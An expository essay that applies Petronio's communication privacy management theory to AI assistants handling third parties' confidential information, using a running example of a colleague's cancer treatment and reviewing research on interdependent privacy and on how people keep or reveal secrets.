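# Boundary-management theories of privacy and how AI assistants handle information about other people

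## How AI assistants come to hold other people's information

Boundary-management theories of privacy describe how people decide whom to tell about their private affairs and on what conditions. The best known is communication privacy management (CPM), which the communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed. In CPM, a person who confides in someone still owns the information, and the listener becomes a co-owner who shares responsibility for it. AI assistants complicate this arrangement. An AI assistant, or agent, is a system that reads a user's data and sends messages or takes other actions for that user. A user who connects one to an inbox, a calendar, a photo library and a folder of notes also gives it access to whatever friends, relatives and colleagues have written or revealed there. Those people are third parties, whose information the assistant handles without acting for them, and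 they may not know that it exists.

Suppose Ana tells her colleague Ben that she is having cancer treatment and asks him not to tell the others at work. Ben will drive her to the hospital on Friday. His AI assistant reads his messages and calendar, and he asks it to "tell the team why Ana and I will miss Friday".

The assistant has enough information to write an accurate message, but doing so would break Ana's confidence. Ben may have wanted something vague and left the wording to the software, or he may have briefly forgotten his promise. Ana's request for silence is in the same message history as her diagnosis, possibly weeks earlier. She does not use the assistant and has not agreed to anything, and she may learn what it wrote only when a colleague offers sympathy on Monday.

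Part of the problem comes from a very common design choice that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call the single-user assumption. Under this assumption, the assistant's information and authority centre on one primary user. They trace it to how large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems on which these assistants run, are built and trained. The template that feeds a conversation to the model usually has one role for human input, labelled "user". The model is trained to respond well to that user, and the human feedback that shapes its behaviour is commonly reduced to a single score, which doesn't separately represent several people who want different things. Ana's message therefore reaches the model as part of Ben's material. A good model may still read her request and act on it, but the format gives her message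 no more standing than a newsletter in the same inbox.

Permissions follow the same pattern, since Ben grants access once, to everything in the calendar. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that draw on sensor and social data, notes that a user may authorise access to a shared calendar without authorising the agent to infer another participant's emotional state or store that participant's private information. Ben's single grant does not make that distinction. One could also doubt that he can agree to anything on Ana's behalf, even though he can open his own calendar to a machine.

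### Interdependent privacy

Researchers call Ana's position interdependent privacy. *Interdependent Privacy (IDP)*, a 2021 encyclopedia entry by Humbert and Huguenin, defines it as the fact that one person's actions or data have privacy implications for others. Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia coined the term in 2013, when they studied social network users who gave outside apps access to their friends' data. Other researchers use the terms collective, multi-party, networked or peer privacy for much the same idea.

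E-mail is the clearest example. In *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy*, Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin (2019) recount how Benjamin Mako Hill ran his own mail server for 15 years, then realized that Google had most of his e-mails anyway because his friends used Gmail. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The company paid Facebook users to take a survey and used their accounts to collect personal information about their friends, who had never granted access.

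The dependence has two sources. One is data that features several people at once, such as a group photo. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which applies the concept to AI assistants, lists meeting notes, group chats, contact lists, collaborative documents and calendar entries among the everyday cases. *Addressing the Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues) describes digital address books as a compelling case that researchers have neglected. An address book consists almost entirely of information about people other than its owner. For such data, *IDP-Bench* distinguishes the primary data subject, whom the information is mainly about, from secondary subjects, about whom it also reveals something. If Ben's calendar has an entry for Friday's drive, Ana is the primary subject and Ben is a secondary one, because the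 entry also shows where he will be.

The other source is correlation between people. Relatives share genes, so one person's DNA test carries information about parents, children and siblings who never took one. Friends tend to resemble each other in age and tastes, which lets an observer guess at one from the profiles of the rest. And people who spend time together are in the same place, so that one phone gives away two locations. Researchers usually model such guesses with Bayes' rule, which Humbert and colleagues set out as follows:

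P(attribute | observation) = P(observation | attribute) × P(attribute) / P(observation)

Here P(attribute) is what the observer believed beforehand, and the left-hand side is what the observer should believe after seeing the evidence. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 2% chance that Ana is in treatment. Ben's shared phone location then shows him at the hospital on a Friday when both of them are away. If this would happen 90% of the time if Ana were in treatment and 1% of the time otherwise, the colleague's estimate should rise to about 65%, although neither Ana nor Ben has mentioned her health. A message from the assistant that left out the diagnosis but mentioned the hospital would do roughly the same damage. *Interdependent and Multi-Subject Privacy*, a thesis that studied location data, likewise found that an adversary who knows when people were together can substantially reduce their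 location privacy.

Humbert and Huguenin also mention that people can reveal others' information without any inference being needed, by passing on, deliberately or by accident, what someone entrusted to them. Ben's request to his assistant carries this risk, and CPM is most useful for this kind of case.

A language model can infer information about other people from the data on one person's phone. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that sent a user's contacts, calendar, current location and only ten photos to two open language models, with prompts that asked for sensitive inferences. They ran it on the phones of 465 people in the United States and showed each person five of the results. About 70% of the inferences concerned the user, 23.9% were worded as being about the user "or someone close to" the user,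 9.6% concerned family or a relationship, and 2.2% concerned a child (the categories overlap). From a calendar entry containing only a name and the word "Ultrasound", the model suggested a medical appointment and a possible pregnancy. An entry with Ana's name and the word "oncology" would be at least as easy to interpret.

Participants rated 48.8% of all inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. These ratings came from the phones' owners, even for inferences about other people, who were not asked. The study also imitated an advertising company building profiles, and its prompts steered the models towards sensitive topics. It is good evidence of what a user's data reveals about other people, but weaker evidence of what an assistant would infer or pass on during an ordinary task.

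### Five pathways to other people

Chen and colleagues set out to map all the ways an assistant built for one user involves other people. They conducted a scoping review, which surveys what a field has studied without pooling the results into one estimate. They searched five research databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 3,470 titles and abstracts, read 237 papers in full and kept 48. They found ten more through citation trails and Google Scholar, for a total of 58 studies.

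From these they extracted 118 "risk instances". An instance is the smallest traceable case in which an assistant organised around one user comes to involve another person and so creates an identifiable risk. Ninety-four rest on evidence the study itself produced, such as interviews or experiments, and 24 on argument alone. In by far the largest group, 52 of the 118, information crosses from one person's sphere into another's. The rest include assistants that confuse speakers, mishandle group plans or obey the wrong person. Chen and colleagues sort the ways other people become involved into five pathways.

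The most familiar of these is shared use, in which several people talk to the same assistant, often through one paid account. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36. The rules that respondents described were most commonly about privacy, and mostly meant not reading each other's chats. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted that they had looked at others' chats. One married couple disagreed about the rule itself, with one spouse thinking that looking was fine and the other that privacy applies between spouses too.

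An assistant can also write to other people or negotiate with their assistants. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *AgentSocialBench*, study networks in which different people's assistants exchange information to complete a task. In one of their instruction texts for the agents, they contrast an excessive message, "Sarah can't hike because she has chemo on Tuesday", with a minimal one, "This weekend would work better for Sarah". Ben's assistant faces nearly the same choice, except that Ben asked it to give a reason.

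When an app serves many users from one cloud server, a flaw can let one user's private data flow into another's session, even if the two never share a conversation. Sen and Liu (2026) look for such flaws in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis*. Chen and colleagues describe one case in which two people ran the same app in separate sessions, and both sessions drew on a cache, a store of recent results, that did not distinguish between the two users.

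Assistants also come to hold information about people who don't use them, such as Ana. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a mailbox that held the owner's secrets and, in one exchange, a friend's. Hussain and colleagues cite a real case in which a journalist gave a chatbot other people's WhatsApp messages for help with drafting an article. Slides from a Stanford University lecture reproduce some of the messages, in which one person discusses whether the article needs any voices besides their own. According to the slides, the published article overlapped by more than 60% with the chatbot's version. The people who wrote to the journalist probably did not think they were agreeing to have their messages given to a chatbot.

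The last pathway is sensing, in which microphones and cameras pick up whoever is nearby. A note-taking assistant records everyone in the meeting, including participants who may never have agreed to it. Voice assistants can also mistake a bystander's remark for the user's and change a request in progress.

A single task can involve more than one pathway. Ben's assistant receives information about Ana, a non-user, and any harm would occur when the assistant acts across users by writing to the team.

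### What the counts measure

Because one risk can involve several people, Chen and colleagues also counted each assignment of a person to a role, for a total of 123. A hundred of these are direct: 56 co-users, 41 people who communicate with the user through the assistant, and three members of groups that share an assistant or its infrastructure. Of the 23 indirect ones, 15 concern sensing or exposure to what the assistant does, and only eight concern people who are present merely as information. In the story of Ben's errand, the colleagues who receive the message belong to the category of people who communicate with the user through the assistant, and Ana belongs to the category of people present merely as information.

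Chen and colleagues' counts do not show that people in Ana's position are rarely at risk. They warn that the counts estimate neither how often harm occurs nor how severe it is. They included only studies that described a traceable risk, and dropped 65 papers at the last stage because they found none, so the review cannot compare risky uses with uneventful ones. They also merged all examples of the same underlying problem within a study into one instance, so Song and colleagues' thirty snoopers count the same as three would have. Some studies, however, contributed several instances. *Agents of Chaos* alone contributed eight of the 118. The literature is also very young, with 38 of the 58 studies dating from 2026 and 30 available only as preprints.

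The figure of eight therefore reflects how much attention researchers have paid. They have mostly studied people who talk to an assistant or hear from one, because those people are easy to recruit and observe. But anyone who has ever written to a person with an assistant is normally present to that assistant as information. The inferences that Radway and colleagues drew from a handful of data types suggest that the small number, if anything, understates the problem.

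The same caution applies to remedies. Chen and colleagues found that studies had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks and had only proposed one for another 70. They found no response to the remaining 16. "Implemented" means implemented in a study, so the 32 are weak evidence of what commercial products do. Some of the tested responses would be relevant to Ben's errand, such as controls that consider the recipient and the purpose before the assistant discloses anything. Those that give affected people some protection of their own mainly deal with sensor data. One crops camera images before they go to a model in the cloud, and others filter out bystanders' voices. Neither approach would have helped Ana, who sent her news to a friend in writing.

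## How communication privacy management theory works

Ana told one colleague about her treatment and attached a condition, though she could have kept it to herself or told the whole office. The social psychologist Irwin Altman thought privacy consisted of choices like this. In a 1975 book and a 1977 article, he described it as the "selective control of access to the self", a process in which people open up to others or close themselves off as circumstances change. He regarded both crowding and isolation as failures of this process, so on his view more privacy is not always better.

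Altman mainly studied people who share a physical space, where walls and distance largely determine who can see and hear them. Palen and Dourish (2003), in *Unpacking “Privacy” for a Networked World*, applied his view to networked technology, where an audience may be large, unknown, far away or years in the future. They described three boundaries that people manage at once. The first is between what a person discloses and what they hold back. The second concerns identity, because people present themselves differently as friends, employees or members of a profession. The third concerns time, because readers may interpret today's remark differently in ten years.

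One of their cases comes from a technology company where staff had heard rumours of layoffs. An employee who needed a conference room for the following week looked through the shared calendar and found that Human Resources had booked every room, all day. Each booking had to be visible for the calendar to be useful, but the pattern revealed a plan the company was keeping confidential.

Petronio also built on Altman, but focused on private information. In 1991 she published a model of disclosure between married couples, which she first called "communication boundary management". *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002) set out her general theory. Her 2013 restatement organized it around ownership, control and turbulence, with eight axioms.

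### Ownership and the making of rules

*Communication Privacy Management Theory*, by Petronio, Child and Hall, sets out the theory's axioms in full. The first is that people believe they are the sole owners of their private information and trust that they have the right to protect it or grant access to it. Whether information is private depends less on its topic than on how vulnerable people feel when they discuss it. One patient may talk freely about a diagnosis that another hides from close family, so a standard list of sensitive subjects would not fit them both.

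Owners control their information through privacy rules, which set who may learn what, how much and when. Petronio and colleagues divide the criteria behind these rules into two groups. Core criteria, such as culture and gender, stay fairly stable over time. As an example of cultural difference, young adults in the United States usually change little about what they reveal after accepting a parent's friend request on Facebook, while some in China change a good deal. For gender, Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, cite research on why people find miscarriage hard to discuss, in which one social rule was "no guys should talk about it". Families also hand down habits of openness or secrecy.

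Catalyst criteria, which change with the situation, are context, motivation, and the balance of risk and benefit. A divorce changes the context, so people can no longer use the rules they had with a former spouse. In one study, undocumented young people's motivation for telling others about their status was to gain support. Female veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder weighed the risk of stigma against the help that talking might bring.

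Catalyst criteria seem to have shaped Ana's rule. Her illness is new, she needs a driver, and she may fear that colleagues will treat her differently. But she told Ben only the rule, not her reasons. A message about "a medical appointment" might be tolerable if she dreads pity, but nearly as bad as revealing the diagnosis if she is worried about a promotion. Ben can follow her request without knowing her reasons, but he can't reliably extend it to a case she didn't mention.

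### How a confidant becomes a co-owner

Before Ana told Ben her news, it was within what Petronio calls a personal privacy boundary. Telling him moved it into a collective boundary they share. Petronio and Reierson, in *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* (2009), describe this as a change in the information itself, which becomes shared property under shared control. Ben now has what they call fiduciary responsibilities, which are duties like those of a trustee to look after something for someone else's benefit.

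Ana probably doesn't think this change means giving up control. According to the CPM Center, a research centre devoted to the theory, people who disclose private information expect to keep total control over it. But the confidant now has a say too. Petronio and colleagues illustrate this conflict with two sexual partners, Jamie and Quinn. Jamie tells Quinn about a sexually transmitted infection, Quinn tells friends, and Jamie finds out from mocking posts on Twitter. Quinn argues that the matter concerns Quinn's health too. This argument has some force because the information is about both of them. Ben could likewise say that Friday's drive is part of his own week, but that would hardly entitle him to reveal why Ana needs the lift.

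How someone came to know a secret affects how bound they feel by it. Deliberate confidants seek the information, as doctors and therapists do, or as Ben would have done if he had asked Ana why she looked unwell. Reluctant confidants receive it without wanting it. Petronio and Reierson give the examples of bartenders and airline passengers who have to listen to a stranger's confession, and say they may feel uncomfortably responsible afterward. Petronio and colleagues add the inferential confidant, who expects to hear such things because of the relationship, as a close friend of Ana's would.

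People who never asked for a secret may see less reason to protect it. *Communication Privacy Management Theory*, a textbook outline from A First Look at Communication Theory, describes these reluctant confidants as often having only a vague sense of responsibility. They may be uncommon among close friends. When McBride and Bergen (2008), in *Becoming a Reluctant Confidant*, asked 110 college students to recall a friend's disclosure that they wished they had not heard, the students said this happened relatively infrequently. Ben is unlikely to be a reluctant confidant because he agreed to help Ana. His colleagues are more likely to be, because if the message to the team contains her diagnosis, they become co-owners of the information without having asked for it or promised her anything.

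Petronio and Reierson also separate shareholders, whom the original owner trusts to follow her rules, from stakeholders, who need some access because they perform a function. A bank is a stakeholder in a customer's finances, but not in the customer's marriage. Ben is mainly a shareholder, and the hospital is a stakeholder. A manager who has to approve Ana's leave might also be a stakeholder, but only in the information needed to approve it.

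### What co-owners have to settle

Once two people share private information, they have three things to coordinate. Petronio calls them linkage, permeability and ownership.

Linkage rules determine who else may know. Owners choose further confidants based on criteria such as closeness, discretion and the topic itself. In a study that Petronio and Reierson cite, people living with HIV most wanted their immediate family to have access to their test results, and least wanted access for people outside the family, such as employers. Ana's request is similar in that it leaves out everyone at work except Ben.

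Permeability rules govern how much information may cross a privacy boundary. Petronio calls boundaries thick when they let out very little and thin when they let out a lot, with most information somewhere in between. People can adjust the thickness through wording. Petronio and Child describe Facebook users who worried about unseen readers and posted deliberately ambiguous messages. Permeability rules also apply between people who already know a secret, who may not be free to discuss it with each other. If Ana has told both Ben and her manager a secret, Ben doesn't necessarily have permission to bring it up with the manager.

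Ownership rules, which Petronio and Child call control rules, determine how much a co-owner may decide alone about sharing information. They range from "tell whoever you trust," which gives a confidant wide latitude, to "don't tell anybody," which gives almost none. Difficulties arise because people are inside several privacy boundaries at once. In Petronio and Reierson's example, a brother tells his sister that he has lost his job, and she assumes she may tell their mother. He considers the news to be between siblings, while she considers it family news.

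The three kinds of rule overlap. Petronio and colleagues use "don't discuss our sexual history with anyone else" as an example of a permeability rule, although by their own definitions it could just as well be a linkage rule. The categories are still useful as a list of questions, and Ana and Ben have answered very few of them:

| Matter to settle | Stated | Implied | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else may know (linkage) | Nobody else at work | Ben should not post the news where colleagues could see it | Whether Ben may tell his wife, who will ask about Friday |
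| How much may pass (permeability) | Nothing | The diagnosis stays out of any explanation | Whether he may mention a hospital, or that he and Ana will be away together |
| Who may decide (ownership) | Nothing | Ana decides, and Ben asks if in doubt | What Ben may do if the manager presses him, or if Ana collapses at work |

The missing permeability rule causes the immediate trouble. The team has to hear something about Friday, but Ana has not chosen a cover story. Her one explicit rule excludes the worst message but doesn't help Ben choose among the others.

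Petronio advises people to state rules openly and soon after the disclosure. DeGroot and Vik (2017), in *We Were Not Prepared to Tell People Yet*, report her warning that a confidant who gets only a hint may not understand how to treat the information, and that hurt feelings can follow. An explicit rule often comes with a phrase such as "Don't tell anyone until I say you can", and Ana used one. Petronio and Child concede that research is inconsistent on whether recipients obey such phrases.

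Hall (2020), in *Between Friends, an “Implicit Trust”*, interviewed 17 people about discussing their mental health with a friend. According to Petronio and colleagues' summary, people do not always create explicit linkage rules, and friends rely on expectations grounded in the friendship. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is. The result does suggest a drawback to Petronio's advice that she doesn't dwell on, which is that someone who recites conditions to a close friend may seem to doubt the friend's loyalty.

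### When the rules fail

Boundary turbulence is the conflict or confusion that follows when co-owners of private information break privacy rules, misread them or never agree on any. Petronio treats it as an ordinary part of life because people rarely negotiate these rules consistently.

Some turbulence comes from mistakes, as when a confidant forgets the rule, lets something slip, or misjudges the place or the moment. A case from Petronio and Reierson shows that this can happen even if the information reaches nobody new. Gloria, a receptionist, was waiting for her doctor to tell her the result of a biopsy. Instead, a nurse phoned her at work, while she was registering people for a workshop, and told her that she had stage-four cancer and should get her affairs in order. Both Gloria and the nurse were entitled to know the result, but turbulence arose because the nurse didn't tell her in the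 way she expected.

A deliberate breach is different, because the confidant knows that the owner wants silence and speaks anyway, out of malice or for personal advantage.

Ownership can also be unclear, which Petronio describes as a fuzzy boundary. Without a shared rule, a confidant uses their own. Petronio and Reierson quote a patient whose new doctor opened the previous doctor's test results on a computer without asking. The new doctor probably saw nothing odd in this, but the patient was surprised and wondered who else could read the file.

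In a confidentiality dilemma, a confidant breaks a privacy rule for the good of the information's owner. Petronio and colleagues imagine a friend who passes on someone's suicidal thoughts because safety matters more than the promise. Petronio and Reierson also describe a woman who carries a disease-causing gene and asks her husband not to tell her sister. He agrees, but then decides that the sister should be tested too, and tells her. The textbook definition of a dilemma as a conflict with the owner's welfare is too narrow for this case, because the husband's breach helps the sister, who never confided in him.

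Suppose the whole team reads on Thursday that Ana has cancer treatment the next day. If Ben forgot his promise, or handed over the wording and didn't check it, he made a mistake. If he remembered and wanted his colleagues to rally round her, he may think he was resolving a dilemma, though Ana will probably call it a betrayal. Had the message mentioned only "a hospital appointment", the case would be one of unclear ownership, because she never said whether that much was allowed. (Whether the assistant could itself count as a co-owner is a separate question.)

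Ana would see the message but not Ben's intentions, so her response would depend largely on what she thinks he intended. People who suspect a misunderstanding may talk it over and agree on better rules, which Petronio calls recalibration. People who conclude that the breach was intentional may reprimand the confidant, tell them less in future or stop confiding in them. Petronio and Reierson describe a patient who didn't tell a new doctor about a gonorrhoea infection, long since cured, because she expected it to affect how he saw her. They list this among breaches of confidentiality, as "preemptive privacy control", but it is better understood as a consequence of distrust, since nobody has leaked anything. Ana may similarly take a taxi and tell nobody the next time she needs a lift.

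### Objections to the theory

The most basic disagreement is over whether rules are the right way to describe privacy. Palen and Dourish, following Altman, write that privacy management "is not about setting rules and enforcing them". In their view, people adjust the boundary continually as the situation unfolds, and explicit settings fail because nobody can live by them, even though file systems and e-mail filters require them. Part of the disagreement is only about the word "rules", since Petronio's rules may be unspoken and change with circumstances and after turbulence. But the two sides still differ on how much people can usefully settle in advance. Ana's request supports Petronio because it gives Ben a clear answer about the diagnosis, though the questions it leaves open support Palen and Dourish.

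A related dispute concerns Petronio's claim that CPM is dialectical, meaning that the pulls towards openness and concealment act on people together. *Communication Privacy Management Theory*, a McGraw Hill textbook supplement, reports that some researchers doubt this. They draw on a distinction by the communication scholars Leslie Baxter and Barbara Montgomery between dialectical approaches and dualistic ones, which treat the two poles as separate. Petronio addressed the criticism in her 2002 book. The dispute matters to communication theorists, but its outcome would not change Ben's duties.

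CPM also gives no fixed weights to its five main criteria for making rules, so it could explain either Ana's decision to tell Ben or a decision to tell nobody. Petronio and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the theory lacks parsimony, and say that researchers usually borrow one or two concepts instead of using the whole theory. They count its usefulness across many settings as a strength, and Petronio and Child report more than a thousand citations and 340 contexts of use. Those numbers show that researchers find the vocabulary helpful, but not that the eight axioms have passed a test together.

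#### Is ownership a right or a feeling?

Petronio's writings support both readings. *A First Look at Communication Theory* quotes her definition of privacy as "the feeling one has the right to own private information", and the first axiom also concerns what people believe. But in the third axiom, people "justifiably" feel that they should be in control, and Petronio and Child write of "rightful control" and of the "legitimacy" of a co-owner's access. A belief can influence behaviour without being justified, so these words add a moral claim that the descriptive theory doesn't justify.

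The difference matters when two people both feel like owners, as Jamie and Quinn do. Petronio and Child discuss another example, a study of 20 young women on their parents' health insurance, in which both the parents and the daughters felt like owners. The women felt they owned their medical information, yet many thought their parents had gained ownership rights by paying for the policy. If ownership is only a feeling, we can use the theory to predict a quarrel in such cases but not to decide who is right.

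Petronio and Child write that even a "sense" of control is important because it can make people feel less vulnerable. That is a good reason to study the feeling, but feeling in control of information doesn't give someone a right to control it. A false sense of control could even lead someone to disclose too much.

Ben's duty, however, doesn't depend on whether anyone can own a fact about Ana's health. He accepted a confidence on a condition, then broke that condition or let it be broken. Petronio and Reierson themselves begin with the philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote of a duty to protect confidences against third parties under certain circumstances. Such a duty rests on trust and on what Ben agreed to. Ownership is therefore best taken as Petronio's account of how people experience private information, with the moral argument made separately.

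#### From how people act to how they ought to act

*A First Look at Communication Theory* says Petronio moves from description to prescription in the principle that co-owners need to negotiate mutually agreeable rules. People frequently don't, so "need" must be advice. Petronio and Reierson say more cautiously that co-owners "ideally" negotiate.

Agreeing on privacy rules early is sound enough advice for anyone who wants to avoid conflict. Petronio and Reierson cite research on stepfamilies in which clear rules about what information could pass between custodial and noncustodial relatives were associated with fewer conflicts. The same textbook outline includes the fair criticism that Petronio gives little guidance on how to negotiate such rules. Petronio and colleagues partly concede this when they call for more research on how people repair a breach.

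A lack of conflict is a poor measure of whether people have acted well. Petronio and colleagues open their chapter with the case of Sam, whose partner was unfaithful. The partner told Sam's friends and asked them to keep quiet, which they did for months. Nothing went wrong by the partner's rules, since every co-owner of the information cooperated, but Sam had the most reason to know and was the only one who didn't. The chapter asks whether the friends should have told Sam sooner. CPM can explain why they felt bound by their promise, but it can't settle whether they should have kept it. That takes something else, such as a view about what friends owe each other.

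#### Co-owners with unequal power

Negotiation requires that both sides be able to refuse. Petronio and Reierson report research in Scottish nursing homes, where staff knew all about the residents' private lives but shared little or nothing about their own. The residents found this disturbing and asked the nurses personal questions to reduce the imbalance. They couldn't realistically have withheld their medical histories until the nurses agreed to better terms.

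Child abuse is a much more serious case. The abuser declares the subject taboo, the family follows the rule, and the resulting thick boundary protects the abuser and isolates the child. Petronio and Reierson call such rules a shelter for harmful information. They also report that abused children tried to regain some control by revealing a little at a time and stopping if the listener ignored or ridiculed them. Petronio and her co-authors do therefore consider power. But they use the same vocabulary of boundaries, rules and coordination for both a confidence between friends and a silence that one person has imposed on another, so a smoothly functioning boundary may be evidence of either.

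Power can also determine who makes sacrifices for privacy. Some of the young women on their parents' insurance delayed treatment, paid for services that the policy covered, or lied, because their parents held the policy and might learn of the treatment through it. The parents may never have demanded anything.

Petronio and colleagues admit that relatively little CPM research examines power differences within relationships, and they ask for more. Ana and Ben are colleagues, and she was free to tell someone else instead. If Ben were her manager, she might have had to tell him to get Friday off, and she would have been in a weak position to insist that he keep it private or to complain if he didn't. He would still be a co-owner under CPM's definition, and the rule between them would be worded the same way.

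## How people treat information that others have entrusted to them

Ordinary confidants repeat a good deal of what they hear, and the people who confide in them tend not to expect it. A considerate person in Ben's position is the obvious model for his assistant, but treating Ana's news as an ordinary confidant would may therefore not be good enough. The evidence about confidants is mostly self-report, in which participants recalled what they had done or imagined what they would do.

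### Whether stated rules work

Petronio advises people to state their privacy rules. *You can't tell anyone but* (Venetis, Greene and colleagues, 2012) examines whether this helps. In a pilot study, 409 college students described such rules and reported that they had not passed information on when the person confiding in them stated one. Next, 167 people described telling someone about a health matter, which they did not expect the listener to repeat, especially if they had stated a rule. Finally, 257 pairs described what they expected to happen to the information in a disclosure they had shared, and what did happen. From the pairs' reports, the researchers concluded that privacy rules have limited effectiveness.

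The study of pairs is the most informative of the three. Confidants who broke a promise may not admit it, and someone who tells a friend a secret usually can't see what the friend does next. Stating a rule has some effect, though a limited one, but it may raise people's confidence more than their protection, so Ana could easily be too sure of Ben.

In one of the nine studies in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets* (Salerno and Slepian, 2022), 180 people read seven scenarios about someone's behaviour, each presented either as a secret or as ordinary information. Participants said they would still tell at least one other person in 41% of cases when the behaviour was a secret, compared with 55% when it was not. Knowing that something was secret therefore made people more discreet, at least in hypothetical cases.

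In another of their experiments, participants imagined that a friend had told them a personal secret, expressed remorse, and asked them not to tell anyone because the friend's spouse might find out. When the secret was something they would not consider morally wrong, 14.3% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 33.8% when it was something they would consider wrong. Everyone read the request, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The results do show that, even after a clear request for secrecy, a confidant's moral judgment of a secret can more than double the share of people who say they would reveal it.

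Many people never state a rule. Steuber and McLaren surveyed 273 adults about times when someone had violated their privacy, and fewer than half had given the confidant explicit rules. DeGroot and Vik collected written accounts of breaches on Facebook and concluded that the lack of explicit rules led to violations. This fits Petronio's theory, but both studies covered only breaches, so they can't show whether explicit rules help prevent them. Suppose 40% of people whose confidants talked had stated a rule. If 40% of people whose confidants kept quiet had also stated one, rules would make no difference.

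Petronio and Reierson cite a study of parents who had disclosed medical information about their children. Although the rule against sharing it seemed clear, other family members were the people most likely to pass it on without the parents' permission, both to relatives who did not know and to outsiders. They had apparently decided that telling was acceptable. Being close to the owner of the information may make a confidant feel more entitled to decide whether to share it, which is a problem for people who choose confidants by closeness.

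### How often people pass secrets on

Salerno and Slepian also asked about real secrets. They gave 150 people a list of 20 common kinds of secret, such as theft, infidelity and unhappiness at work. Participants marked which ones they had learned about someone they knew, and whether they had ever told anyone. They had learned 2,064 secrets and revealed 620 of them, or 30%. A second group of 152 people answered only for secrets that the owner had told them directly. They had heard 1,843 and revealed 475, or 26%. On average, each person in this group had heard about 12 kinds of secret and revealed about three.

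The table shows the rates for some categories. The moral wrongness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, come from the group that reported on confided secrets.

| Secret | Rated wrongness | Revealed, when the owner confided it | Revealed, however learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health problems | 1.5 | 18% | 28% |
| Romantic desires while single | 1.6 | 30% | 25% |
| Discontent at work | 1.9 | 31% | 37% |
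| Abortion | 3.8 | 16% | 23% |
| Physical self-harm | 6.3 | 30% | 40% |
| Cheating at work or school | 6.7 | 18% | 28% |
| Sexual infidelity | 8.6 | 30% | 31% |

The list has no category for physical illness, so the closest match to Ana's news is mental health problems. Confidants had revealed 24 of the 131 such secrets they knew about. This suggests that Ben would probably keep quiet, though Ana might not have told him if she had known there was a nearly one in five chance he would repeat it. Participants considered a single person's romantic desires just as innocent as a mental health problem but repeated them far more often, perhaps because they thought the person with the secret had less to lose.

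These percentages are rough. Participants reported whether they had told "anyone", so a confidant who told a spouse counts the same as one who told the whole office, and some may have had the owner's permission. Both would make people's conduct look worse than it was. But people also forget their indiscretions or prefer not to admit them, which would make the figures too low. The two groups also came from different recruitment websites, so the gap between 30% and 26% is poor evidence that being confided in makes people more loyal.

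Telling a secret to several people is a substantial risk even if each of them is fairly loyal. If each of three confidants had a 26% chance of talking, independently of the others, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of them talked.

### Revealing a secret as a punishment

CPM covers misunderstanding at length, but some confidants understand the rule and want to hurt the owner. People often hide their misdeeds to escape punishment. Salerno and Slepian proposed that moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust, drives others to reveal those misdeeds as punishment.

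The researchers first tested this on two news stories. In one, hackers published the user data of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. In the other, a hacker stole patient records from a British abortion provider. He never released them, but the researchers changed the article to say that he had. The more strongly participants believed that the affairs or abortions were wrong, the more they agreed that exposure was an appropriate punishment. In later experiments, participants were more willing to expose a person who had acted on purpose than one who had done the same thing by accident. They were also more likely to reveal a friend's misdeed if nobody had punished it yet.

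The evidence is more mixed for real secrets. When participants had learned a secret by any route, each extra point of wrongness they gave it on the ten-point scale was associated with 9% higher odds of having revealed it, but wrongness had no detectable overall effect on secrets that the owner had confided. Salerno and Slepian found two opposing tendencies among the confided secrets. Participants who judged a secret more wrong tended to feel more outrage and approve more of punishment, and both reactions were associated with telling. After controlling for these reactions, however, people were more likely to keep the secrets they judged more wrong, perhaps to protect a person who had trusted them.

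The participants gave their opinions after the disclosure. Someone who has already exposed a friend has a reason to decide that the friend deserved it, so the opinion may partly result from the disclosure.

Participants also disapproved, on average, of revealing a secret to punish someone, and this held for all 20 kinds of secret, including hurting another person. They had kept secret 70% of the sexual infidelities that people confided to them, so Sam's friends, who kept quiet about an affair for months, behaved as most confidants do. Punishment motivates some disclosures, but it explains a minority of conduct and has little bearing on the case of a colleague with cancer.

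People who reveal another person's secret often look bad to observers, even when those same observers say it was the right thing to do. A George Mason University (2024) article reports this finding from a series of studies by the management scholar Einav Hart and her colleagues, who began with posts from "Am I the A-hole?", an online forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. A confidant who breaks a promise for good reasons may therefore still lose the trust of people who hear about it.

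### What follows a breach

People whose secrets are leaked are no more forgiving than those observers. Most respondents to Steuber and McLaren's survey blamed the confidant. Since fewer than half had stated explicit rules, at least some blamed someone they had never told to keep quiet, evidently because they thought the confidant should have known. Ana would have a stronger complaint because she did tell Ben to keep quiet, and using software to write the message would probably not excuse him.

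McLaren and Steuber (2013), in *Emotions, communicative responses, and relational consequences of boundary turbulence*, examined how such turbulence affected relationships. Hurt, fear and keeping one's distance were associated with damage to the relationship. So was anger, both alone and together with "distributive" responses, which are hostile ones such as accusations. "Integrative" responses, in which people try to work the problem out together, were associated with improvement. Anger was also associated with improvement, so an angry reaction doesn't by itself mean that the relationship is over, and what the angry person does next may matter more.

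Recalibrating the rules seems to help. Steuber and McLaren found that people who did so reported more forgiveness, more improvement and less damage than those who did not. People who felt able to confront the other person were more likely to start the conversation. But many owners stopped sharing similar information with the person who had let them down. Fewer than half of those who did share again stated explicit rules the second time, although Petronio recommends doing so.

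The benefits of talking may have another explanation, since people with a sound relationship and a minor grievance find it easier to raise the matter and would probably have forgiven each other anyway. A survey of remembered incidents can't separate the two explanations. The two papers share authors and both report a sample of 273 adults, so they probably describe the same survey and shouldn't count as independent findings.

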